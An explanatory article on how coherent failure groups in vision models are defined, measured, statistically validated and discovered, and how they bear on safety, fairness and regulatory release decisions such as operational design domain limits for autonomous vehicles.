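# Why coherent failure groups matter when deciding whether a vision model is safe and fair to deploy

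## What a coherent failure group is and what a release decision involves

A vision model is a computer program that analyses an image to determine, for example, what it shows, where the objects in it are, or whether an X-ray contains signs of disease. Engineers train the model on labelled example images rather than writing its rules by hand. They then test it on images it has not seen and usually summarise the results as average accuracy. That average can be high even when the model often fails on one recognisable kind of image. Researchers call such a set of images an error slice, a blindspot or a systematic error, and the term "failure group" here covers all three.

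Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the hypothetical example of a company that wants to put a new object detector into a self-driving car. An engineer takes dash-cam photos from field tests and runs a slice discovery method on them, an algorithm that searches test data for failure groups without a prior list of what they might be. The output is a few groups of photos, which are of little use until someone looks at one group and describes what its photos have in common. In this example, the person finds that the detector misses stop signs in snow. The company can then send test cars to snowy regions to gather more images, or delay the roll-out where it snows and go ahead elsewhere.

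The sentence also has to be true. If the detector does just as well in snow, the company has worked on the wrong problem, and the extra training may make the model worse on other images. Johnson and colleagues measured how often people get such sentences right.

### How to count errors

In classification, the model gives a whole image a label, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole", and an error is a wrong label. In object detection, the model locates each object, typically by drawing a box around it, so it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. Testers usually score each class by dividing the number of pixels assigned to it in both the model's output and the correct labels by the number assigned to it in either.

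How a test counts errors limits which failures it can find. Johnson and colleagues used sets of photos that all contain the same object, and counted an error whenever the model failed to detect it. By this measure, a model that reports a stop sign in every photo makes no errors. A team worried about cars braking for nonexistent signs would need a second test. Segmentation scores have a different weakness. They hardly change when a model misses a distant pedestrian entirely, because the pedestrian covers very few pixels.

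Detection and segmentation also complicate the idea of a group of images. In a single photo, a model may find a stop sign in plain view and miss another half hidden by a snowy branch. Zhang et al. (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that for these tasks a discovery method has to reason about individual objects and their spatial relationships. They add that most existing benchmarks for discovery methods cover only the classification of whole images.

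### The definition and the performance gap

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a coherent set of images on which a model performs significantly worse than on the rest of the data. A set is coherent if its images are united by one concept that a person can understand. In practice, a person should be able to put the concept into words and recognise it in new images.

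The concept doesn't have to involve the picture's main subject. Plumb and colleagues cite skin cancer diagnosis models that relied partly on the ink marks some dermatologists draw beside a lesion, and so performed differently on images with and without the marks. A team that compared results only by patients' age, sex and skin tone could easily have missed this.

For the second condition, Johnson and colleagues use a measure called the performance gap:

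performance gap = accuracy on all relevant images − accuracy on the images in the group

In symbols, gap(f, G) = acc(f, D) − acc(f, G), where f is the model, D is the full set of relevant images and G is the part of D that belongs to the group. The claim "f underperforms on G" counts as correct if the gap is larger than a threshold τ, which is 0.2 in the main results. Suppose a detector finds 85% of all stop signs in the test photos but only 55% of those in snow. The gap is 0.30, so the claim counts as correct. If the detector instead finds 70% of the signs in snow, the gap is 0.15 and the claim counts as incorrect, even though the detector still misses 30% of those signs.

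So a threshold that suits an experiment may be far too lenient for a release decision. The choice of D also matters. Johnson and colleagues compare stop signs in snow with stop signs in general. If D instead held every object in every photo, a low score in the group might only mean that stop signs are hard to detect. For a system about to be deployed, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) adds that developers should sample their data from a well-defined description of the conditions in which the system will operate.

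The two definitions differ slightly. Plumb and colleagues compare the group with the rest of the data, while the formula compares it with all the data, including the group. If the group makes up a share s of D, the gap equals (1 − s) times the difference between the rest and the group. This hardly matters for a rare group, but if a group makes up half of the test images, a difference of 0.30 becomes a gap of 0.15, which falls below the threshold.

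Photos seldom come with a label for snow, so someone has to look through the stop-sign photos and mark the snowy ones before the team can measure the gap. This is slow and may produce only a small sample, in which chance alone can create a sizable gap. A detector that truly finds 85% of snowy stop signs will find 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in fifteen, and the team will then see a gap of 0.15 or more where none exists.

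### What a failure group is not

A single error is not a failure group, because it can fit several descriptions equally well and gives no error rate for any of them. For example, a stop sign that a model misses in a snowy photo may also be on a bend, behind a parked van and photographed at dusk.

A random set of errors is not a coherent failure group either. If an engineer draws photos at random from everything the model got wrong, the set has a 100% error rate, but probably no single description fits all the photos. Plumb and colleagues use this point to criticize evaluations that judge a discovery method only by the size or error rate of the groups it returns, since a random set of errors would score very well.

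A cluster of errors may be useful even if nobody can describe what its images have in common. Many discovery methods work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images, arranged so that similar images lie close together. Images that are close together do not always look alike to a person, so a method can return a tight cluster with no theme that anyone can name. Developers can still pass that cluster directly to a training algorithm that tries to correct the model. But without a description, a regulator could not write it into a permit, and a hospital could not tell its radiologists to watch out for it.

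The most misleading case is a nameable group on which the model does well. Discovery methods favour images with errors, so they can return an unrepresentative part of a group. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. If there are 200 such photos and the method returns only the 20 that the model gets wrong, the description fits every returned photo, but the model's accuracy on the group appears to be zero. The only way to discover the true accuracy is to check the 180 photos that the method left out.

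A real failure group can still be described wrongly. If the model fails on all zebras, "zebras with people" is too narrow, and a repair aimed at that group may not fix the failures on other zebras. A description can also be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a newer discovery method, gives the example of men with blonde hair, a group that can hide separate failures on young men and on men with rosy cheeks. A release decision based on too broad a description bars the system from work it could do well.

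### The decisions open to a developer or regulator

When a team finds a failure group, it can usually do more than approve or reject the release. At least six decisions are possible, and each depends on knowing something different about the group.

| Decision | For the stop-sign detector | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Launch everywhere | The gap is small, or its consequences are acceptable |
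| Release with limits | Allow driverless operation only when there is no snow | A description clear enough for the car or its operator to apply on the road |
| Delay | Hold back the launch in snowy regions | Where and when the group occurs |
| Repair | Gather snow images and retrain | Snow really is the problem, and retraining does not harm other groups |
| Monitor | Launch, and log missed signs together with the weather | How to recognise the group in the records |
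| Withdraw | Take the cars off the road | No narrower limit would contain the harm |

A company can combine several of these, for instance by launching in dry regions while it gathers snow images elsewhere.

In driving, the standard term for these limits is the operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives a definition from the engineering body SAE, which says these conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. "No snow" is one such restriction. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a manufacturer that applies to deploy driverless cars to identify the domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also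 identify conditions, including bad weather, in which the cars cannot drive themselves reliably. A well-described failure group could be listed in that part of the application.

According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, if a developer cannot show that a vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, those conditions may need further restrictions. Under the same guidance, the vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. This is demanding for the stop-sign car because it has to notice that snow has begun to fall, perhaps with the same cameras that struggle in snow.

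Such limits are less common outside driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, and notes that most assessments of algorithms cover a system's general properties but leave out the conditions of use. For a chest X-ray model, a comparable statement might list the types of scanner and patient for which the developers have tested it.

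Regulators need legal powers that match these options. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could respond to violations of the 2018 rules only by suspending or revoking a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles and froze at intersections in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Since April 2026 it can itself reduce a company's fleet, limit the hours of operation or the operational design domain (by area, road type or weather, for example), or require a test driver in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

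The DMV used its powers in this way in November 2026 against the robotaxi company Waymo. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". In one incident, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo said that there was no collision and nobody was hurt. To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV identified a specific condition and a series of incidents, but it cited no error rate, and so no performance gap as the formula defines it. The ban also covered far more than that condition, since most stretches of freeway are not under construction. The incidents do not establish that the vision system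 was at fault, because a car can enter a closed lane either when it fails to see the cones or when it sees them and plans badly.

California's rules allow for this kind of uncertainty. The state DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless somebody restricts or stops operations before an investigation is complete. A regulator can therefore act on a plausible description of a failure before checking the diagnosis.

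### What "safe" and "fair" mean

Every vision model makes errors, so "safe" has to mean an acceptable level of risk rather than no harm at all. The UN regulation on automated driving adopted on 24 June 2026 requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) ties the same standard to the intended context of use. A detector that is safe in a desert city can therefore be unsafe in a mountain town.

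There is less agreement on what makes a risk unreasonable. An SAE proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have regulators consider how frequent and severe a problem is within the declared domain. This is close to expected harm, the sum over all kinds of error of each one's likelihood multiplied by the damage it does. A model is safe in this sense if its expected harm is acceptable. A large performance gap on a group may add almost nothing to the total if the group almost never occurs or the errors do little damage.

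A model is fair, in the sense used here, if the differences in who bears its errors are acceptable. Johnson and colleagues cite the finding of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that commercial facial recognition models were significantly less accurate on the faces of women with darker skin. The total expected harm from such a model could be low, yet most of it could fall on the same people. A model can also be fair but unsafe, as when a detector often misses pedestrians but does so at the same rate for every kind of pedestrian.

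How much harm or inequality is acceptable is a legal and political question that measuring a performance gap can't settle. But the kind of failure group affects which release decisions are possible. A company can keep its cars out of the snow, though it would lose some business and inconvenience people in cold places. Excluding darker-skinned women from a service because its face recognition works badly on them would replace one unfairness with another. When a failure group is made up of people, a limit on use often has to apply to everyone. Otherwise, the developer has to repair the model or hold it back.

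## What arithmetic shows: averages, exposure and the need for a name

A model's average error depends on the mix of images as well as on the model. Divide all the images a system will meet into groups that do not overlap, such as clear weather and snow. Each group g has an exposure p_g, the share of real use in which its members occur, and an error rate e_g, the share of its members that the model gets wrong. Out of N images, p_g × N belong to group g, and the model gets p_g × e_g × N of those wrong. Adding up the groups and dividing by N gives

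overall error = Σ p_g × e_g

where Σ means the sum over all groups.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a company has to choose between two pedestrian detectors. Model A misses pedestrians in 1% of clear images and 20% of snow images. Model B misses them in 1.19% of images, whatever the weather. Snow makes up 1% of the company's test set, so A's overall error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%, the same as B's.

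The company plans to launch in a city where snow makes up 15% of the images. A's error there would be 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% = 3.85%, more than three times B's. If the company doesn't use A in snow, A's error falls to 1%, which is lower than B's.

| Where the model runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 1% snow | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| City, 15% snow | 3.85% | 1.19% |
| Same city, no driving in snow | 1.00% | 1.19% |

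If snow makes up a share s of the images, A's error is 1% + 19% × s. The models tie only when s is 1%, the share in the test set. The company should prefer B if there is more snow than that and A if there is less. It could also run A in clear weather and switch to B in snow, which would avoid leaving its cars idle whenever it snows and give an overall error of about 1.03%. A team that knows only the two averages has no reason to consider how often it snows or whether to switch models.

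The calculation carries over to a new city only if the error rates within each group stay the same there, and they may not if, for example, the new city has heavier snow. Results in *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) allow a check on real images. A model trained to label faces as male or female was tested on two sets of photos. It got 5.4% wrong in the first set, where 21% of the faces were women's, and 9.9% wrong in the second, where 44.6% were. Its error rates barely changed between the sets for women (23.1% and 21.6%) or for men (0.7% and 0.4%). Combining the first set's error rates with the second set's share of women gives a predicted error rate of 10.7%, fairly close to the actual 9.9%.

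That forecast was accurate partly by luck. In the first set, the model's error rates were similar for black women (20.4%) and other women (23.4%). In the second set, which has labels for skin tone instead of race, the error rates were 39.8% for darker-skinned women and 5.2% for lighter-skinned women, which happened to average out to roughly the rate for all women in the first set.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give a real case of two models whose equal accuracy on older images hid a difference that mattered later. Both models sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and both were right on 61% of a validation set of older images. On images from 2016 to 2018, one scored 56% and the other 53%. On the later images from Africa, the scores were 38% and 33%. Exposure need not be the whole explanation, because the models may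 also have become less accurate within each region as the landscape changed.

### Why people must be able to recognise the group

Nobody can tell whether an image belongs to the group "all images the model got wrong" without knowing the right answer, which the system lacks on the road. For example, nobody could enforce a rule that lets model A drive except where it will miss a pedestrian, because any device that could apply the rule would already have found the pedestrian. Judged only by its effect on overall error, this would still be the perfect failure group, since fixing it would bring that error to zero.

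Snow is different, because a company can establish that it is snowing from a driver, a weather forecast or a sensor, without knowing whether anyone is in the road. A name also lets the company estimate exposure in places where it has never driven. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) present a template for arguing that the perception part of a driving system is safe enough. They suggest taking the frequency of rain and poor visibility from weather bureaus, and the frequency of different vehicle colours and shapes from sales statistics. There are no such statistics for a cluster of images that nobody can describe, so the company would have to collect images in a new city to find out how often the cluster occurs there.

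A description of a failure group also lets people judge whether the group matters for their own use. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports a search for failure groups in a popular image classifier, which suggested that the classifier struggled with photos taken inside cars and photos of racing cars. The researchers point out that Waymo may not care much about car interiors, but the broadcaster ESPN, which shows Formula 1, would care a lot about racing cars. They also argue that a children's hospital should probably not use a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients. Nearly all of that hospital's patients are young, even though such patients may be a small share of the test data.

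Some failures may also be predicted without describing them in words. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor for detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The monitor tracks statistical summaries of the detector's internal activity from frame to frame and aims to flag objects the detector is missing or about to miss. If such a monitor is reliable, a car could slow down without anyone knowing what the flagged scenes have in common. But the warning comes only once the car is in the scene, which is too late to help the company decide where to launch.

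### From errors to expected harm

Some errors do far more damage than others. If c_g is the average harm from an error in group g, then

expected harm = Σ p_g × e_g × c_g

In the test set with 1% snow, A and B have the same error rate. Out of 10,000 images, A misses pedestrians in 99 clear images and 20 snowy ones, while B misses them in about 118 clear images and one snowy one. Suppose a miss in snow does three times as much harm as a miss in clear weather, because the car needs longer to stop. If each clear-weather miss counts as 1, A's total harm is 159 and B's is about 121. If cars instead drive so slowly in snow that a miss does only a third as much harm as one in clear weather, A's total is about 106 and B's is about 118, so A is the safer model.

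Salay and colleagues apply the same logic to crashes. For each dangerous scenario, they multiply how often it occurs by the probability that the model makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it and the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. In one scenario, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Failing to see an oncoming vehicle is worse if that vehicle is moving fast, so they suggest repeating the calculation for each level of severity. They don't count harmless errors, such as missing a distant car.

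Multiplying the separate averages for two conditions can give the wrong figure for how often they coincide if the conditions tend to occur together. Salay and colleagues note that rain or snow is more likely to spoil visibility when the road is also slippery. A company that multiplies the yearly average for poor visibility by the yearly average for slippery roads will therefore underestimate how often its cars encounter both at once.

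Their sum also includes a term for crashes in scenarios that the analysis missed. This term could be based on a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. That would assume that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers, which is doubtful for vision models because they can fail on things that people see easily.

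Expected harm can stay low while a small group faces a very high error rate, so a fairness audit has to look at each group's error rate, e_g. Equal rates are not enough, because a developer can equalize error rates by making the model worse for everyone else.

### Why repeated looks may not help

A car's cameras take many frames per second, and a program called a tracker links the detections over time, so missing an object in one frame may not matter. How much tracking helps depends on whether the misses are independent.

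*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 20% of frames, independently each time, the chance of 14 misses in a row is 0.2¹⁴, or less than two in ten billion. Suppose instead that snow hides one stopped car in five, so that the detector misses that car in every frame but always finds the others. The miss rate per frame is still 20%, but the chance of 14 misses in a row is now 20% as well.

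Real detectors fall between these extremes. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector's results at nearby moments are highly correlated because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one of their examples, a lidar detector loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker built to treat misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to about 11%. If the tracker allowed for persistent misses, the estimate would be 87.5%.

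A shared cause does not always make errors persist. Salay and colleagues give two reasons why a system might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by falling rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas a reflective car body causes the same problem in every frame. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved, and that a tracker can often fill such gaps. The label "snow" could cover both kinds of failure. Falling flakes may hide a pedestrian for an instant, while a white coat against a snowbank may hide one until the car is very close. A team that reports only the miss rate per frame cannot tell these failures apart, so it should also measure how long the misses last.

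Even short gaps in detection can be dangerous. In highway simulations, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of runs when the system failed to detect the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a typical case in which the detector misses a pedestrian until 2.5 seconds before a potential collision.

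In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. After each switch it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it could not use repeated detections to work out that she was crossing the road. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

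Fortune (2019) quotes investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber had ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow, but not on roads where people might cross away from a crosswalk. Vision was only part of the problem. Radar and lidar also contributed to the wrong classifications, the system's design limited emergency braking, and the safety operator was looking down at a phone.

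### How many images a claim needs

The examples so far treat error rates as known, but a team has to estimate them from a sample. If model A misses pedestrians in 10 of 50 snow images, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. In the city with 15% snow, A's overall error could plausibly be from 2.5% to 5.8%. Even the lower figure is twice B's 1.19%, so 50 images are enough to prefer B there, provided the team has measured B well, but not enough to show that A's error rate in snow is below, say, 25%.

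For a safety argument, Salay and colleagues use the upper end of the interval. By their formula, with m for the measured error rate and N for the number of images, the bound at the 99% level is

m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N)

which is about 35% for 10 errors in 50 images.

A team needs about 680 snow images to estimate a 20% error rate to within three percentage points. If snow makes up 1% of the data, the team would have to draw about 68,000 images at random to get that many. A team that knows it is looking for snow can send cars out when it snows. It still needs many different scenes, because hundreds of frames of the same few pedestrians tend to repeat the same errors.

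Medical researchers have the same difficulty with small groups of patients. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that its estimates for such groups were imprecise and that it may have had too little data to detect differences between them. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) finds that real test data can, by chance, badly overstate or understate a model's performance on a group. The synthetic test data it proposes as a remedy had smaller worst-case errors. For a vision model tested on snowy scenes, synthetic images would work only if the artificial snow caused the same failures as real snow.

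Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a team tests 200 groups at the usual 5% significance level, and the model does no worse on any of them than elsewhere, the team should expect about 10 false alarms. If instead 10 of the 200 are real failure groups and the test catches 8 of them, the other 190 still produce an average of 9.5 false alarms, so more than half of the flagged groups are false alarms.

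Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer two ways to deal with this. To flag problems, they limit the expected share of flags that are false. They tried this on COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and held the expected share of false flags to 10%. To certify that a model does well enough, they compute bounds that hold for all groups at once. They justify this stricter standard by arguing that wrongly certifying a model does more damage than wrongly flagging a group. However, the bounds are loose for small groups, so an auditor may be unable to clear a rare group even if the model does well on it.

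Slice discovery methods make the problem worse because they search a vast number of possible groups and return the ones on which the model appears to perform poorly. A simple safeguard is to find and name the group in one set of images, then measure the gap in another.

### The objection that some subset always fails

Every imperfect model fails on some subset of its data, so a sceptic could say that failure groups prove nothing. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) concede in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that anyone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They compare this to overfitting, or mistaking the accidents of one dataset for a general pattern.

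Checking only a short list of groups fixed in advance can miss unfairness to people who belong to more than one of them. Imagine a population divided evenly by race and by gender, and a classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race get a positive result, but no black women do. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later work which found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the fairness test for each single attribute but violate it for combinations.

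Their solution is to check a large family of groups with a limited structure, such as every combination of a set of attributes. Because a simple rule defines each group, the family cannot reproduce every possible pattern of errors, which keeps the amount of data needed manageable. Suppose a team wants to estimate, for each group, the share of all images that belong to the group and that the model gets wrong. By a standard bound, about 1,800 images are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points for 200 groups at once, with 95% confidence. For 200,000 groups, about 3,200 images are enough.

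Five percentage points of all images is far too coarse for a group that makes up only 1% of them. Kearns and colleagues accept this limit in their definition of fairness, which multiplies a group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and requires the result to stay below a threshold. With error rates in place of the rates they use, model A's result for snow is 0.01 × (20% − 1.19%), or about 0.19 percentage points, in the test set. In the city with 15% snow, it is about 2.4 points. With a threshold of one point, model A passes on the test set and fails in the city. A model would pass such an audit however badly it treated a very small minority.

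Computation also limits auditing. A rule that picks out a group with unusual results also helps predict the classifier's decisions. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a family of groups is essentially as hard as learning the best such rule, which in the worst case is infeasible even for simple families. Standard learning algorithms often do well in practice but cannot guarantee that no bad group remains. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a variant of the problem, but shows strong limits on extending it to richer families.

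Kim and colleagues reach a similar position with what they call multiaccuracy. For every group in a chosen family, they require that

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

where f(x) is the probability the model gives for image x, y(x) is the correct answer (0 or 1), c(x) is 1 if x belongs to the group and 0 if not, and α is the tolerance. A matching condition with the sign reversed covers predictions that are too low. If the family contained every possible group, meeting the condition would require learning the right answer for every image, which is impossible from a small sample. So the guarantee covers only groups that a learning algorithm can identify from the image. That excludes "all images the model got wrong", unless the errors follow a pattern that an algorithm can learn, in which case a developer can use the pattern to correct them.

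The two-model example shows why the choice of family of groups matters. Li and colleagues measure a model by its average loss on the worst group that makes up at least a given share of the data. If the loss is error and weather defines the groups, the worst 1% of the data for model A is snow, with an error rate of 20%, while model B's worst 1% has an error rate of 1.19%. If any set of images may count as a group, the worst 5% of the data contains all of a model's errors plus some images it got right. The error rate on that 5% is 1.19/5, or about 24%, for both models, so they tie, as they did on average error.

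*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) found a similar pattern in training. It compared ordinary training with two methods that prepare a model for a worse mix of data. The method that prepares for any reweighting of the examples gave about the same results as ordinary training. The method that prepares only for changes in the mix of known classes or subclasses lowered the worst-case error in 11 of 12 comparisons, though sometimes by very little, and usually raised the ordinary error somewhat.

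None of these replies requires a group that a person can name. Li and colleagues grouped satellite images by data such as location, year and cloud cover. Their measure, calculated from only the older images, identified the model that later did better, and they did not have to describe the worst group. Kim and colleagues' algorithm had no labels for race or gender, yet the faces it scored highest were all women's in the first round and all darker-skinned women's in the second. People supplied those descriptions by looking at the photos.

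Someone who studies 20 errors for long enough will probably find a phrase that fits them, such as "pedestrians in red near a parked van", so naming a group is not enough to answer the sceptic. The phrase should count in a release decision only if the model also does badly on new images that fit it.

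## Experiments with planted failures: how reliably can the groups be found?

Nobody has a complete list of the failure groups in a real model, so researchers can't measure what share of them a slice discovery method finds. They therefore plant failures by training a model to fail on a chosen group, such as photos of zebras, and then check whether the method finds that group without being given any information about it.

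### How Domino searches

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method of the same name. The first step passes each test image through a vision-language model, which relates images and text. For ordinary photos this is CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP embeds images and phrases in the same space, so a photo of a snowy street should lie close to the words "a snowy street".

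Next, Domino sorts the images into clusters. It uses each image's embedding z, its correct label y and the tested model's prediction ŷ. The fit between an image and cluster j is

p_j × N_j(z) × P_j(y)^γ × P_j(ŷ)^γ

where p_j is the cluster's share of the images, N_j is a bell-shaped distribution over embeddings, and P_j gives how common each label or prediction is in the cluster. Domino adjusts the clusters until the images fit them as well as possible. A high γ favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of error throughout, possibly at the expense of a common theme. A low γ does the reverse. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, fit 25 clusters, and keep the ones in which labels and predictions differ most. If 95% of the images in a cluster contain a stop sign but the model reports one in only 40%, Domino will probably return that cluster.

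Finally, Domino describes the cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, so that the remainder reflects the snow rather than the stop signs. It then searches a list of typically 10,000 phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder. Domino can't describe a theme that is missing from the list.

### Domino's own benchmark

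To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one known failure group. Of these, 984 used photos, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They created the failures by making a subclass rare in the training data, tying the correct answer to an irrelevant feature, or giving some of a subclass's images wrong labels. A setting counted only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the group.

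Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photo settings, its top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure. The name was among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of cases.

For one kind of failure, where the model relied on an irrelevant feature, simply sorting photos by correct label and prediction, without embeddings, worked better than Domino's clustering. This makes sense because if a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drain used to treat them, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be on X-rays without a drain, and a radiologist who looks through the misses may well notice this.

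The benchmark scored each returned group by its ten top-ranked images, so a method could do well by finding a small, unrepresentative part of the planted group. Plumb and colleagues give an example from Domino's published results. The planted failure was on people wearing glasses, but the returned images showed men wearing glasses. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the model is biased against men.

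### Methods that use the model's own embeddings

Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot, which needs no vision-language model. For each test image in a class, it takes the numbers from the tested model's last layer before the output and compresses them to two dimensions. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, then clusters the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which puts large groups with many errors at the top.

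Although the confidence coordinate gets a weight of only 0.025, including it raised the share of planted groups that PlaneSpot found from 57% to 95% in 20 trial set-ups. Compression also helps. In a separate trial, PlaneSpot found 85% of the groups with two dimensions and 53% with sixteen.

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, also start from the last layer, but they don't divide up all the images. Spotlight looks for one ball-shaped region in which the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, is as high as possible. The region must cover a minimum share of the data, or it would shrink to the single worst image. Spotlight then reduces the losses of the images it has covered and searches again. The minimum is a matter of judgement: regions with 0.1% of the images tended to have no clear theme, while regions with 10% took in too many images that the model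 handled well. For vision models the researchers settled on 2%.

When run on a model trained to predict the perceived gender of a face, Spotlight returned side views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Since nobody knew all of this model's failures, the result doesn't show how many of them Spotlight missed.

### SpotCheck: a test with a complete answer key

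Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to measure what a search for failure groups misses. Its images are computer drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in features such as colour, size and texture. The model has to detect whether an image contains a square. In each of 100 set-ups, the researchers chose one to three failure groups, each defined by five to seven features, such as pictures with a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text. They gave every training image in those groups the wrong label. The resulting models were about 99% accurate outside the groups and almost always wrong inside them, so there were few unplanted failures.

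A returned group "belongs to" a planted group if at least 80% of its images come from it. The planted group counts as found if all the returned groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Suppose there are 200 photos of zebras. A method returns one group of 100 images, 90 of which are zebras with people, and another of 90 images, 80 of which are zebras alone. Both groups belong to "zebras" and together they cover 170 of the 200 photos, so the method has found the group. Either one alone would be too narrow. Two rates follow from this:

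discovery rate = planted groups found / all planted groups

false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no planted group / all returned groups

Plumb and colleagues then repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large public collection. Models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted failures were groups like "zebras" or "elephants with people". Because the task was harder, the researchers lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

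| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, COCO photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow (a decision tree) | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On photographs, even the best method missed about half of the planted groups under the more lenient rule. There is no false discovery rate for COCO because the models may also have had natural failures, and a returned group that matches no planted group could be one of them. The rates for drawings make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out set-ups in which a method found nothing and ignore groups low on a method's list.

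PlaneSpot's lead deserves some caution because the same team designed the method and the test. On COCO it scored 0.10 higher than Domino, with a standard error of 0.05 on each score. In a smaller test on bird photos, the two methods scored 0.61 and 0.57, again with standard errors of 0.05.

The best embedding also depends on the images. Replacing CLIP in Domino with the tested model's own embeddings raised its discovery rate on drawings from 0.64 to 0.80. In Domino's own benchmark, the same replacement lowered the precision score on photos by nearly 15 points. CLIP learned from web images, which look more like everyday photos than drawings of striped squares, so it may also work poorly on lidar images or factory scans.

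### What makes a group hard to find

Every method did worse on both drawings and photographs as the number of planted groups rose from one to three. This is a concern for using these methods on real models, which may have many failures. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mostly planted only one group.

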